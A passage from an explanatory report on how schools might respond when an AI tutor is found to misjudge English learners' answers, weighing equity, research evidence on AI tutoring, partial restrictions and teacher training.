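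Some schools shouldn't start using AI tools. Susanna Loeb, who directs the Stanford initiative behind a large review of AI in schools, says in Meltzer's *AI tools might help teachers. Students?* that she wouldn't use these tools in a district that doesn't want to plan lessons and homework around them. Without that planning, she says, they have some negative effects on learning.

Checking may also not be the best use of a teacher's time. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) reports on a Stanford research brief which found that human oversight of AI tutors improved pupils' engagement but not their achievement. That oversight meant guiding pupils and stepping in when needed, so the finding doesn't measure the value of catching wrong judgements. Still, talking to the five pupils for a quarter of an hour might help them more than spending that time reading the tutor's replies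 to them. The strongest results in the brief came from AI tools that help human tutors, not from tools for pupils.

### Pupils who might lose help

A cautious head teacher might respond to the warning by stopping English learners from using the tutor. Those pupils would then lose its explanations and hints as well as its unreliable judgements, while their classmates kept using it. Chantler-Hicks reports that the Department for Education (DfE) already describes access to tutoring as "deeply unequal", because children from wealthier families are far more likely to get it. Many English learners' families can't afford a private tutor to replace the AI one.

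Pupils who stop using an AI tutor may lose only a modest amount of learning on average. *One Click Away* reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, in which pupils used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, during their daily remedial maths sessions. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. That gain comes from the exercises and the tutor together, so a pupil who lost only the tutor would probably lose less than the full gain.

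English learners may differ from the average pupil, though. Loeb told Meltzer that AI tools can be "quite powerful" for supporting pupils who are learning a new language, as long as teachers track whether those pupils benefit.

What pupils get instead of the AI tutor also matters. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) describes the Faculty of Education study, in which 149 students aged 16 to 18 worked on maths problems above A-level standard. The researchers randomly assigned each student to a human tutor, Khanmigo Lite or a web search with its AI features off. After two rounds of 20 minutes, 5.8% of those with a human tutor felt stressed, compared with 19.2% with the AI and 32% searching the web. The students with the human tutor also attempted the most questions.

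In a study of one session at one college, the researchers suggest that an AI tutor could be a "middle option" between a teacher and studying alone. If so, moving a pupil from the AI tutor to a teacher should help, but leaving them with a search engine may make things worse. The study was small and didn't look at pupils whom the AI tends to misread, so it can't settle the question for English learners.

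The rest of the research cannot do so at present either. Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, reviewed the 20 strongest studies they could find and concluded that the effect of AI on educational equity was largely unexamined. By November, AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) covered 52 studies. Only five of the new studies of tools for pupils took place in American schools, and the review warns against generalising from its findings.

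Keeping a bad AI tutor for the sake of equal access isn't fair either. If wealthier pupils have human tutors and English learners have software that wrongly rejects more than a fifth of their answers or accepts incorrect ones, the two groups aren't getting equal help.

It is usually best to restrict only the task affected by the warning and let pupils keep using the tutor for everything else. The five pupils in the Year 9 class can keep the tutor's explanations and hints while the teacher reviews its judgements. If the school does withdraw something, it should name a replacement and a date to reconsider. For example, if a pupil loses 20 minutes a week of feedback on answers in Telugu and English, the school might arrange 20 minutes with a bilingual teaching assistant. If it can't find anyone, practice without marks may be better than nothing, as long as the pupil and the teacher both know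 that the tutor's judgements are unreliable.

### Time, staff and training

The procedure depends on things that a teacher can't arrange alone. The school has to set aside time for the trial of 20 answers and the weekly checks. It should assign one person to read the statement and the change log and tell teachers when an entry changes. It also needs somebody who can read the pupils' languages. A school may have no Telugu speaker, but a local authority or a group of schools could share one. Teachers also need permission to overrule the tutor without justifying each case to a manager.

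Official training in England covers more general risks. The government offers all school and college staff free videos called *Safe use of generative AI in education* (2025), which it updated in May 2026. The module on risks deals with safeguarding, ethics, data and intellectual property. Teachers need to know about these, but they can't learn from a general module which answers a particular tutor misjudges.

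*Ministers to trial AI tutoring in England's schools* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the DfE has promised staff "clear, practical training" alongside the tutoring tools. That training could teach the parts of the procedure that apply to any product, such as reading a failure rate, running a small trial and choosing between the four kinds of use. The developer would then supply examples from its own tutor.

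An hour of training would be enough to start. Teachers could mark a dozen real answers, then see how the tutor judged them, including four that it got wrong. They would try to say what those four had in common before the trainer gave them a written rule like the ones in the traffic-light experiment. They could spend the rest of the hour practising how to overrule and report a judgement in the actual software.

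One training session probably won't be enough for the whole year. *QEDA Deploys AI ‘Mama Maths’ to Help Teachers Tackle Pupils’ Maths Gaps* (Ogundare, 2026) describes an eight-week pilot in Nigeria of an AI platform that analyses pupils' written maths. Teachers had three days of training, and the organisers planned to visit each school twice to support them. After seeing how much help the teachers needed, the organisers visited every week instead. The pilot tested whether the platform was practical, not whether the visits improved teachers' judgement, but it suggests that schools should budget for support after the initial training.

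For the science tutor, that might mean ten minutes in a department meeting each half-term to compare tallies, and a short new session whenever the developer changes the base model. The teacher should also keep the class's seating plan together with the one-page summary and the list of who uses the tutor in which way. Without those two pages, a supply teacher who takes over in November and sees "not understood" beside a pupil's name will have no reason to doubt it.
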